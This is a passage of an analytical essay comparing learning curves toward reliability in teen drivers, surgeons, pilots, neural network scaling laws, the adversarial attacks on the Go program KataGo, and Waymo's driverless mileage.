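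A fair objection is that "turning left" is a coarse category. A left turn at dusk with a cyclist hidden behind a van may be new even to someone who has made thousands of left turns. Police reports can't show whether a driver made a familiar turn carelessly or faced an unfamiliar combination of familiar things.

### What supervised practice can do

If the trouble lies in everyday driving, more supervised practice should help. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) looked for this effect in 82 Virginia teenagers whose cars carried cameras from the permit stage through their first year of driving alone. The researchers divided them by hours of practice on the permit into two groups of 41, which averaged 17 and 53 hours. According to *New study*, an announcement from Virginia Tech, whose transport institute led the work, the group with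 less practice had 17 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving, compared with 12 for the other group.

The study's design can't establish that more practice reduces crashes and near-crashes, though the National Academies summary concludes that it "does reduce" them. Nobody assigned the teenagers to their groups, and parents who find time to supervise 53 hours of practice may differ in other ways that make their children safer. The group that practised more also drove more hours in every later phase. If crash rates per hour fall as people drive more, that group would have a lower rate even if its members had learned nothing from supervised practice.

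Other results in the study make a simple causal explanation harder to believe. The benefit appeared mainly among girls, and boys who had practised more had a higher rate than other boys both on the permit and early in solo driving. In a second set of 55 teenagers, those who drove more in their first six months alone had a lower rate during those months but a higher one afterwards. The statistical model also accounted for only a few recorded traits of individual drivers, so a handful of unusually risky teenagers could explain more of the gap than the significance test allows for.

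I would still expect practice to help somewhat, but even at face value the effect is modest.

A 30% difference is small compared with the eightfold rise in crashes and near-crashes when supervision ends. The practice was also fairly limited in both groups, with only about 10% of it at night and 86% to 90% of trips on familiar routes. Randomly assigning families to more practice, or to more varied practice, could separate the effects of practice from differences between families.

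### Smooth averages and sudden changes

A group's crash rate can fall smoothly even if no driver in it improves gradually. Jessica Mirman, Daniel Mirman and Allison Curry argued this in 2019, using data on more than a million teenage drivers in three countries. They found that the data fitted gradual learning less well than a model in which each driver's risk drops abruptly at a different time (Farley, 2019, *Analyzing data from more than 1 million teenagers sheds new light*).

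In the simplest version, every driver starts at a high crash rate and has the same chance each month of dropping permanently to a lower one. If that chance is 7% and the lower rate is 68 per 10,000, the group's average follows the same kind of curve that fitted New Jersey's five-year record, even though each driver improves only once.

If some drivers are more likely than others to switch to a lower crash rate, the group's average crash rate can fall in a way that resembles a power law. Suppose all drivers begin at 250 crashes per 10,000 drivers a month and drop to 50 when they switch. A third of them have a 50% chance of switching each month, a third have a 10% chance and a third have a 2% chance.

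| Month | Quick third yet to switch | Middle third yet to switch | Slow third yet to switch | Group's crash rate | Power law, 250·n^(−0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 98% | 209 | 203 |
| 4 | 13% | 73% | 94% | 170 | 165 |
| 8 | 1% | 48% | 87% | 140 | 134 |
| 16 | 0% | 21% | 74% | 113 | 109 |
| 32 | 0% | 4% | 53% | 88 | 88 |

The group's crash rate stays within 5% of the power law throughout. The third who learn fastest produce the steep early fall, and the third who learn slowest produce the long tail. The exponent is 0.3, close to the 0.27 that Foss and colleagues fitted to North Carolina's crashes. The good fit they found therefore can't show that each driver's crash rate follows a power law.

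Other evidence is needed to tell whether the change is gradual or sudden. The Mirmans and Curry cite two brief pre-licence programmes: a rigorous on-road driving evaluation and computer-based training in anticipating hazards. Using their model, they explain the effects of both as sudden drops in risk. These effects count against the idea that only miles driven matter, although a short course could also teach several small things at once.

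Individual records show at least that the average is a poor guide to individual drivers. Guo and colleagues found high-, moderate- and low-risk groups among their teenagers, and risk declined over time only in the moderate group. The high-risk group's risk stayed high for all 18 months. In *A Bayesian finite mixture change-point model*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2018) estimated when each teenager's risk changed and found that the timing varied substantially. Their method assumes that a change point exists, so it can't test whether the change was sudden.

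Nobody knows what would trigger a sudden drop in crash risk. *Teen driver system modeling* notes that drivers who have recently crashed have a lower risk afterwards, for unclear reasons. The crash may frighten them into driving more carefully, or their parents may take away the keys. A driver's improvement could also be partly sudden and partly gradual. Mirman (2019), in *A dynamical systems perspective on driver behavior*, warns that averaging within a person can hide how change happens, just as averaging between people can. Someone might learn to handle left turns one week and night driving six months later, and their total risk would seem to fall gradually.

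The estimate of four years and 30,000 miles for a driver to become reliable therefore describes a group. In the example above, the group's crash rate first falls below 100, or twice the lower rate, in month 23, although no individual driver ever had a rate of 100. More than half of the drivers had reached the lower rate by month 7, while a quarter were still as likely to crash in month 23 as on their first day. Driving records would not identify that quarter, because someone who stays at the higher rate has a 56% chance of going 23 months without a crash.

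## Practice curves of surgeons and pilots

Driving may be a poor guide to other skills because almost everyone learns it, the training is short, and few people check on drivers after the test unless something goes wrong. Surgeons and pilots train for longer and under closer supervision, and researchers have also studied how their serious failures vary with experience.

### The law of practice

The power law of practice is a general claim in psychology about how people improve. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed it in 1981 after finding the same kind of curve in tasks as different as making cigars, reading inverted text and tracing a shape in a mirror. In *Strategies in Skill Acquisition*, Anglim (2011) treats it as a law about how long a task takes, and writes that over 100 years of research have not fully explained how that time changes with practice.

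Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort disputed the power law in 2000. They argued that individuals usually follow an exponential curve, and that the power law appears when researchers average people who learn at different speeds, as can happen with new drivers' crash rates. Evans and the same three researchers later pointed out in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2023) that improvement doesn't always slow down steadily. In a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined, they found support for a delayed exponential, in which people speed up slowly at first, then faster, and then level off.

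If each person's rate of serious failure also fell exponentially, reliability would come fairly soon after competence. But these studies mostly measure average speed on simple tasks, so the law of practice is little help in predicting rare, serious failures, whichever formula is right.

In surgery, speed and safety can level off after very different amounts of practice. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a systematic review, covers keyhole removal of the prostate, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera. In one study in the review, a surgeon's operating times stopped improving after about 80 operations. In another, surgeons used to open surgery needed 700 operations to get past the learning curve for complications, and less experienced surgeons needed 250.

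### Bile-duct injuries

The best-known surgical learning curve comes from keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The surgeon must cut the small duct leading to the gallbladder, and the worst mistake is to cut the main bile duct instead. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a review of keyhole surgery, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of open operations. When surgeons took up the keyhole method in the early 1990s, the rate rose to 0.5–1.5%.

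Most of the surgeons had learned the method in courses lasting one to three days, then operated without structured supervision. They already knew how to remove a gallbladder, but the camera gave them a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle, and they could no longer feel the tissue with their hands.

Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, analysed 8,839 laparoscopic gallbladder removals by 55 surgeons. They report that 90% of the 15 bile-duct injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Those early cases made up at most 1,650 of the operations, so their injury rate was at least about 0.8%. The remaining 7,000 or so operations had one or two injuries, a rate of about 0.02%.

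Chance could have exaggerated the drop, but even by a cautious calculation, the early rate was at least six times the later one. The later rate is surprisingly low, since injuries in open surgery had only fallen below 0.2% after a century. Luck or unreported injuries may have made it look lower than the true rate. Some of the improvement may also not be due to personal practice. Surgeons had taken up the method within a few years of one another, so by the time of their later operations the whole profession knew more about it and had better equipment.

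Injury rates stayed low at some hospitals. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy after the learning curve* reports no bile-duct injuries in 1,674 consecutive keyhole operations at one institution. If the true injury rate were 0.18%, a run of that length without an injury would occur about one time in 20. Keyhole surgery there was therefore probably at least as safe as open surgery had been, but the record doesn't show how much safer.

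Supervision can hide the early part of the curve. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2017) compared 151 keyhole operations by a trainee surgeon with 277 by experienced surgeons. The trainee took 21% longer on average, but neither group had a bile-duct injury. Senior staff presumably helped to prevent mistakes. The sample is also too small to tell us much about injury rates, since even at the 0.8% rate from the early 1990s, a surgeon would have about a 30% chance of completing 151 operations without an injury.

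The problem returned when surgeons began using robots for the same operation. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) studied 637,765 gallbladder removals between 2010 and 2019, using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found that injuries fell as surgeons did more robotic operations, but that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the average injury rate of the keyhole method.

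Of the 4,443 surgeons who used the robot, 87% used it fewer than 10 times. Most therefore fell far short of the estimated time to reliability, and the estimate depends on the few who operated often. The estimate is about ten times Moore and Bennett's figure of 30, partly because Sheetz and colleagues used a stricter standard. They required a new method to become as safe as an established one, whereas Moore and Bennett's figure marks the point by which most injuries had happened.

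### Cancer recurrence after prostate surgery

A surgeon usually finds out about a bile-duct injury within days. Cancer that returns after prostate removal may take years to show up, which makes it much harder to learn from.

In *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*, Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007) studied 7,765 men whose prostates were removed in open surgery by one of 72 surgeons at four American academic hospitals. For each patient, they counted how many of these operations the surgeon had already done. They defined recurrence as a rising level of PSA, a protein doctors use to detect prostate cancer, and adjusted for how advanced each patient's cancer was.

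The predicted chance of recurrence within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250, a difference of 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.1). Improvement began to level off only at about 250 operations. On logarithmic axes, the slope between 10 and 250 operations is −0.16, almost the same as for New Jersey drivers in their first six months.

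The plateau mostly reflects the disease rather than the surgeon's skill. In a later analysis of the same patients, recurrence approached zero for the most experienced surgeons (1,500 or more operations) when the cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. Some of the other patients had cancer that no surgeon could have fully removed. Their recurrences limited how far the overall rate could fall, so the overall curve flattened at 250 operations even though surgeons were still improving.

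Surgeons with poor results might also attract few patients and stop doing the operation, which would make experience look more useful than it is. Vickers and Cronin (2010) describe in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* how the team checked for this by repeating the analysis with only surgeons who had done at least 100 operations. The original result held in the team's checks and among patients treated after 1995, by which time the shift towards finding prostate cancers earlier through PSA screening was largely complete.

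According to Vickers and Cronin, surgeons who had not done a fellowship, an additional period of specialist training, started with about the same recurrence rates as their colleagues but did not improve with practice.

Surgeons learned keyhole prostate removal more slowly than open surgery. *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) analysed 4,702 patients of 29 surgeons in Europe and North America. The chance of cancer recurrence fell only from 17% to 16% as a surgeon's earlier operations rose from 10 to 250, then fell to 9% by 750.

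Experience of open surgery seemed to worsen results. Among surgeons who had done 100 keyhole operations, the predicted recurrence rate was 20.1% for those who had previously done open prostate removals and 7.8% for those who had not. Vickers and colleagues suggest that the first group may have been fitting what they saw on the screen to a mental picture of the anatomy from open surgery. Prior experience can therefore slow a learner down, even when both tasks have the same purpose and involve the same organ.

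The keyhole result is harder to separate from progress in the technique, because the data begin with the first patient ever to have the operation. When the team added the year of surgery to their model, the surgeon's experience no longer had a statistically significant effect. The effect became significant again once they also accounted for previous open surgery. Drop-out is a less likely explanation, since the five surgeons with at least 250 operations improved more than the group as a whole.

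### An operation with little sign of a curve

Robot-assisted prostate surgery may be an exception. In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, Bravi, Dell'Oglio and colleagues (2023) applied much the same method to 8,101 patients of 46 surgeons and found no statistically significant relationship between surgeon experience and recurrence. Vickers was also on this team, so a difference in statistical approach is unlikely to explain the different result.

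Surgeons using the robot did improve on another measure. *Positive Surgical Margins After Anterior Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2024) examines how often cancer reached the cut edge of the removed tissue, a sign that some may remain in the patient, among 13,090 patients of 74 surgeons. The rate fell until about a surgeon's 500th operation.

| Surgeon's earlier operations of that type | Open: recurrence | Keyhole: recurrence | Robot: recurrence | Robot: cancer at the cut edge |
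|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9% | 17% | 17.5% | 26% |
| 250 | 10.7% | 16% | 17.3% | 21% |
| 500 | | | | 18% |
| 750 | | 9% | | |
| 1,000 | | | 15.9% | |
| 2,000 | | | | 14% |

The recurrence figures are for five years after surgery. The studies defined recurrence differently and adjusted for different mixes of patients, so the table shows how results for each type of surgery changed with experience but can't be used to judge which type is best.

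Bravi and colleagues suspect that simulators and structured training let surgeons who use robots learn more before their first patient, but they had no information on how the surgeons in their study had trained. The robot may also be easier to use, because it gives a magnified three-dimensional view and removes hand tremor.

The study could still have missed a curve. More experienced surgeons treated more advanced cancers, and incomplete adjustment for this would hide some of their improvement. Experience did have a significant effect among patients whose cancer was confined to the prostate. I think the curve is more likely to have become much shallower than to have disappeared. Even so, a fall of 1.6 percentage points over 990 operations is small compared with 7.2 points over 240 in open surgery.

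### Accidents by flight hours

Private pilots are supposedly at especially high risk soon after they qualify. General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026) reports that Paul Craig, a flight instructor and researcher, used 40 years of accident data to place the greatest risk of an accident between 50 and 350 flight hours. He thinks this is because these pilots have mastered the aircraft and become overconfident, but have little experience of rare and difficult situations.

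When Craig first made this argument in 2001, he relied on the number of accidents at each level of experience. Many more pilots have 200 hours than 5,000, so the less experienced group would have more accidents even if everyone were equally safe. AOPA, an association of American pilots, recommends comparing accidents per 100,000 flight hours instead, and says that differences in flying conditions and equipment also matter.

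William Knecht of the US Federal Aviation Administration tested the idea twice. In *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012), he fitted curves to accident counts and concluded that the dangerous period might be wider than Craig thought. In *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015), he also included pilots who had not had accidents. Of the 67,687 pilots in the data, 1,868 had a serious or fatal accident between 2003 and 2007. Among pilots with an instrument rating, which allows them to fly in cloud and poor visibility, differences in the number of pilots explained about 71% of the pattern in the accident counts.

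A dangerous period remained after Knecht divided accidents by pilots, but it came later. Putting different flight hours into the fitted formulas gives these annual risks of a serious or fatal accident:

| Total flight hours | Pilots without an instrument rating | Pilots with an instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.26% | 0.11% |
| 250 | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| 500 | 0.95% | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.16% |
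| 2,000 | 0.40% | 0.58% |
| 5,000 | 0.26% | 0.15% |

The risk peaks near 500 hours for pilots without the rating and near 830 for pilots with it. Knecht concludes that relatively high risk may last well beyond 2,000 hours. He considers the predictions fairly reliable only up to 250 hours for the first group and 500 for the second, so both peaks fall outside the reliable range.

A larger problem is that these are risks per pilot per year, and some pilots fly far more than others. Pilots with an instrument rating flew about 275 hours a year, compared with 67 for the rest. Their yearly accident risk was slightly higher, 0.63% against 0.57%, but they had far fewer accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2.3 against 8.5.

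The same problem could distort the curve within each group. The formula gives a pilot without the rating the same annual risk at 78 hours as at 5,000, but a beginner is probably less safe per hour flown. Beginners' annual risk may look low because they fly less, and because people who gave up soon after qualifying still count as pilots without accidents. Knecht's method assumes that all pilots fly the same number of hours a year. He acknowledges that this is false for individuals, but expects a large sample to reduce the error. A large sample won't reduce it if hours flown per year change systematically with experience.

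Total hours are also an imperfect measure of practice. A professional pilot's total includes commercial flights, which are much safer than private ones, and a pilot who makes short trips does more take-offs and landings per hour. Supervision also affects risk. Knecht cites Craig's finding that risk is low for students, rises when they first fly alone and falls again with experience, much as it does for new drivers.

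### The size of the gap

Surgeons in the prostate studies were already operating on patients when they had done 10 or fewer of these operations, so 10 is a reasonable upper limit for time to competence. The licence is the natural marker of competence for pilots, and Knecht's data on licensed pilots begin at 45 flight hours.

| Skill and measure of failure | Time to competence | Time to reliability | Ratio |
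|---|---|---|---|
| Open prostate surgery, recurrence | 10 operations or fewer | about 250 operations | 25 or more |
| Keyhole prostate surgery, recurrence | 10 operations or fewer | 750 operations or more | 75 or more |
| Robotic prostate surgery, cancer at the cut edge | 10 operations or fewer | about 500 operations | 50 or more |
| Robotic prostate surgery, recurrence | 10 operations or fewer | no clear improvement | no gap found |
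| Private flying, serious or fatal accidents | about 45 hours | possibly over 2,000 hours | possibly over 44 |

We can't calculate a ratio in the same units from the gallbladder studies, but a course of one to three days was evidently not enough to prevent injuries in the next 30 operations.

Where there is a gap, these ratios fall within the drivers' range of 10 to 200, so driving does not look unusual. The figure for pilots is the weakest because it depends on annual risk. It also describes a level that many pilots never reach. A pilot who qualified with 45 hours and flew 67 hours a year would need 29 years to reach 2,000 hours.

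The surgeons' ratios would be smaller if the count included their years of general training. A surgeon doing their tenth prostate removal has spent far longer in operating theatres than a new driver has spent on the road. Earlier practice also goes uncounted in the one measure without a clear gap. If Bravi and colleagues are right about simulators, robotic surgeons may need as much practice as anyone else but do more of it before they operate on a patient.

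## How neural networks learn common and rare cases

A surgeon's record lists individual operations, including those that went badly. Researchers who train neural networks usually plot a less specific measure, the average error on a test set (examples kept out of training). They plot it against the amount of training data, the amount of computation or the size of the network, measured by its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes experiments in which average error fell as a power law in each of these quantities, as long as neither of the other two limited the network. If the network's size is fixed and it sees each example only once, the data and computation curves are the same curve in different units.

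For a language model, the error is usually measured as loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss there is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/2, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 1/1,000, the loss is 6.9. The curve shows the average loss over all the tokens in the test set.

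### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula they fitted to the results takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model they built on the strength of them:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The floor, E, is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable and several words could sensibly come next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited network and B/D^β the extra loss from limited data. In an infinitely large network, the case in Patel's essay, A/N^α would vanish but B/D^β would remain.

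The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made their software stop before it found the best fit. They had also rounded the constants in the published paper. Their constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants are consistent with about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

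| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Data needed to cut B/D^β tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | about 3,200 times as much |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 540 times as much |

The correction made language models look like much faster learners by this measure. The figure of 540 is rough, since varying the corrected β by two standard errors in either direction gives values from 290 to 1,200. More data also can't remove most of the loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times as much data would lower the loss to 1.93.

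Researchers still use the formula as a baseline, and have fitted similar curves to networks that drive cars. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Chinchilla approach "widely used", and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) starts from it before adding a penalty for training on the same data repeatedly. The formula's constants are less certain. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two ways of choosing training runs on Wikipedia text gave values for A of 239 and 4.26 million. A small change in the exponent α can offset a large change in A, so two very different sets of constants can fit the same runs but give different predictions for larger ones.

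In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation across one large set of training runs, but its errors were two to three times as large outside the range it had been fitted to as inside it. The paper's new formula had less than half Chinchilla's error when predicting larger models or larger datasets, but did only slightly better on the most distant predictions.

### What the average leaves out

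Even a perfect forecast of average loss would give little information about any one serious error. Suppose one token in a million is a drug dose in a medical note, and the model gives the correct dose a probability of 1/1,000. Together, these tokens add about 7 millionths to the average loss. The standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03, over 4,000 times as much. The model could go from nearly always getting the dose wrong to always getting it right without visibly changing the loss curve. It could also get worse at doses while average loss kept falling.

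A smooth average can hide sudden changes too. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) examines networks trained on artificial data generated by several levels of grammar-like rules. When the rules are equally common, the error hardly falls until the network has seen enough examples to learn the rules, and then it drops steeply. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of levels. When some rules are much rarer than others, the paper's conference version shows that the error in a classification task follows a power law instead. The smooth curve can therefore be the sum of many steep drops, with those for the rarest rules coming last. Similarly, the average performance of a group of new drivers can improve smoothly even if each driver improves suddenly.

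### The chance of meeting an unseen case

Hutter derives a power law for a learner that, like the one in Novikov's simple model, fails only on types of case it has not seen before.

Let p_k be the probability that a case is of type k, with the types numbered from most to least common. After n cases, the chance that type k has never come up is (1 − p_k)^n. The learner fails on the next case if that case is of type k and type k is new, which has a probability of p_k·(1 − p_k)^n. Adding this up over all types gives the failure rate:

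e(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

The factor (1 − p_k)^n is close to 0 for types much more common than one in n and close to 1 for types much rarer than that. So, roughly, the learner has seen every type more common than one in n and none of the rarer ones.

Now suppose that p_k = C·k^(−(1+α)), where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Zipf distribution, and its α has nothing to do with the α in the Chinchilla formula. The boundary between met and unmet types is where p_k equals 1/n. Solving for k gives

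k* = (C·n)^(1/(1+α))

The failure rate is roughly the total probability of all types beyond k*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

e(n) ≈ (C/α)·k*^(−α), which is proportional to n^(−α/(1+α))

This is a power law with an exponent b of α/(1+α). If α is 1, b is 1/2, as in Novikov's model. A tenfold cut in failures then takes 100 times as many cases, because with that much more experience the learner gets only 10 times as far down the list of types, and the types beyond that point have a tenth of the combined probability that the remaining types had before. A smaller α means a heavier tail and slower progress. If α is 0.5, a tenfold cut takes 1,000 times as many cases, and if α is 0.1, it takes 100 billion times as many.

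The result depends on an unlimited supply of rare cases. Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, where the learner could classify a word only if it had seen that word before. A power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the failure rate later fell faster than the power law, because a finite text has a finite number of different words.

Good measurements of p_k are rare, but the learner's own records are enough to estimate the unseen share. The chance that type k comes up exactly once in n cases is n·p_k·(1 − p_k)^(n−1). Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is the failure rate after n − 1 cases. So the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases, estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new type. This is the Good–Turing estimate. The table applies it to the model with α = 1.

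| Cases seen | Types seen | Types seen exactly once | Chance that the next case is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,381 | 691 | 0.069% |

However long the learner practises, half of the types it knows are ones it has met only once. Similarly, more than half of the different words in Hutter's book appear only once.

The estimate gives the total share of unseen cases but not how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely cases are divided into types, which is also a problem with left turns in the crash records.

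### Generalisation and targeted practice

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but maintains that it captures a true reason for the curves researchers observe. Like Novikov's model, it leaves out generalisation, which may let a network that has learned to recognise cyclists and vans cope with a new combination of the two. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) groups Hutter's model with others that link a network's progress to how common different features of the data are. On that view, more training helps because the network learns rarer features, each of which it can apply to many cases it has never seen.

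When a network generalises, the frequency of cases may no longer determine the exponent. In the experiments on artificial grammars, the Zipf distribution controlled the exponent when the network had to classify examples, but when it had to predict the next token, the exponent depended only on the levels of rules. Language models predict next tokens, so it would probably be meaningless to put the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 into Hutter's formula and derive an α of 0.58 for the world's text.

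Developers can also change how often each type appears in training. In the model with α = 1, the 1,000th type comes up about once in 1.6 million cases. If a developer makes the first 1,000 types equally likely to appear, about 7,500 cases are enough, on average, to include them all. The failure rate in ordinary use is then 0.061%, which is lower than after a million cases of ordinary experience. Developers can collect rare cases deliberately, simulate them, or give more weight in training to those already collected. Repeating the whole dataset does not help in this model, because doing so adds no new types.

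But someone has to know which 1,000 types to supply. A simulator can only produce the situations its design allows, and giving rare cases extra weight doesn't help with a case that nobody has recorded. Simulation also makes it harder to compare neural networks with people. Byrnes argues that even if AlphaZero had played all but 100 of its games against itself "in its head", the total number of games would still be an important fact about how it learns.

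### KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It plays at a superhuman level and has also been trained specifically on a rare weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, but amateur players could beat the attacker.

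The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same approach works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo's average failure rate is Σ p_k·f_k, where p_k is how often position type k comes up and f_k is how often KataGo mishandles it. Ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, so p_k is tiny and even an f_k close to 1 barely affects the average. An opponent who can steer the game toward such a position raises p_k to nearly 1, and KataGo then loses almost every game even though its skill has not changed. Its worst-case failure rate is the highest f_k that an opponent can reach, and self-play gives little information about that rate.

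In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including training games that started from hand-written positions containing such rings. These made up 0.08% of training games at first, and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then adapted the attacker to the retrained networks. The table shows how attackers that used rings did against successive versions. The second result for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

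| KataGo network | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't show whether KataGo got safer from one version to the next. It does show that retraining made the attacks harder but didn't remove the weakness. For comparison, the December 2023 network could play at a superhuman level with 64 search steps per move.

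Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, but fewer when KataGo searched further. The rule hardly ever affects which move is best, so KataGo had probably learned to ignore it.

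A more thorough repair also failed. Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, the network learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the network. The final network could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 search steps. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, won 81% at 512 steps.

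These attackers all used rings, which differed in size, position and what lay inside them. People find the differences subtle and each version about equally easy to defend against, but what the network learned about one version carried over poorly to the next. Although KataGo generalises very well in ordinary play, against these attacks it behaved much like Hutter's learner, which has to see every type for itself. People can also easily explain the defence to a novice, which gives them a large advantage in sample efficiency, although that advantage comes partly from language, which KataGo does not have.

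Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They ruled out one alternative by training a Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it had the weakness too. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the kind KataGo used and trained the network on a million human games. On 24 games from the original attacker, this reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But those games were attacks on a different program, and KataGo's retrained networks had also coped with old attacks and then lost to new ones.

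KataGo's ordinary play remained extremely strong in 2026. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against it and won the next two, according to a Korean newspaper report (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. A Chinese newspaper's account of the second game describes him protecting his early lead with careful play rather than setting traps (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

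The best human player thus needed a head start against KataGo, while the 2022 attacker, which amateurs could beat, did not. KataGo has continued training since Tseng and colleagues tested the May 2024 network, so their results don't show how vulnerable the current version is. Shin's games don't show this either, because they tested KataGo's strength in normal play.

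## Self-driving cars from first demonstration to driverless service

Self-driving cars also learned their first skills quickly but took far longer to become reliable. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published a description of ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van using a camera and a laser range finder. He trained it on 1,200 simulated images of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. The van then followed a 400-metre path through woods on campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

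In 1995, Pomerleau and his colleague Todd Jochem rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles. The program only had to keep the van in its lane, because the two men worked the accelerator and brake.

Google's self-driving car project began in 2009 with about a dozen engineers. One of them, Dmitri Dolgov, recalls in George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World’s Most Trusted Driver*, that several had come from a 2007 contest in which robot cars drove around a mock city on an abandoned air base. The team's first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the safety driver taking over, and they reached it in 2010. They needed only one such run per route, no matter how many earlier attempts had failed.

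The fastest learner was a network that Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve trained by trial and error in a small car (*Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2018). Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver stepped in. After about 20 minutes of trials, it could follow a 250-metre stretch of road.

None of these cars could have passed a driving test. ALVINN and Wayve's car met no traffic or junctions, and the 1995 van could not brake. Google's cars came closest, but they drove routes chosen in advance with an engineer ready to take over. Most human beginners need about six hours to learn to steer, brake, turn and hold a lane reasonably well. A network that learns to hold a lane in 20 minutes may learn that skill as fast as a person does, but lane-keeping is a small part of the test.

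### From the first rides to 271 million miles

In 2015, Google's project gave its first ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel, to a blind man in Austin. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years after that ride and ten years after the long routes. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study from the road-safety institute IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

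| Date | Waymo's total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| End of 2020 | about 0.1 million |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | over 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

The later totals come from Waymo's own disclosures, some of them as reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper. More than half of the miles were driven after September 2025.

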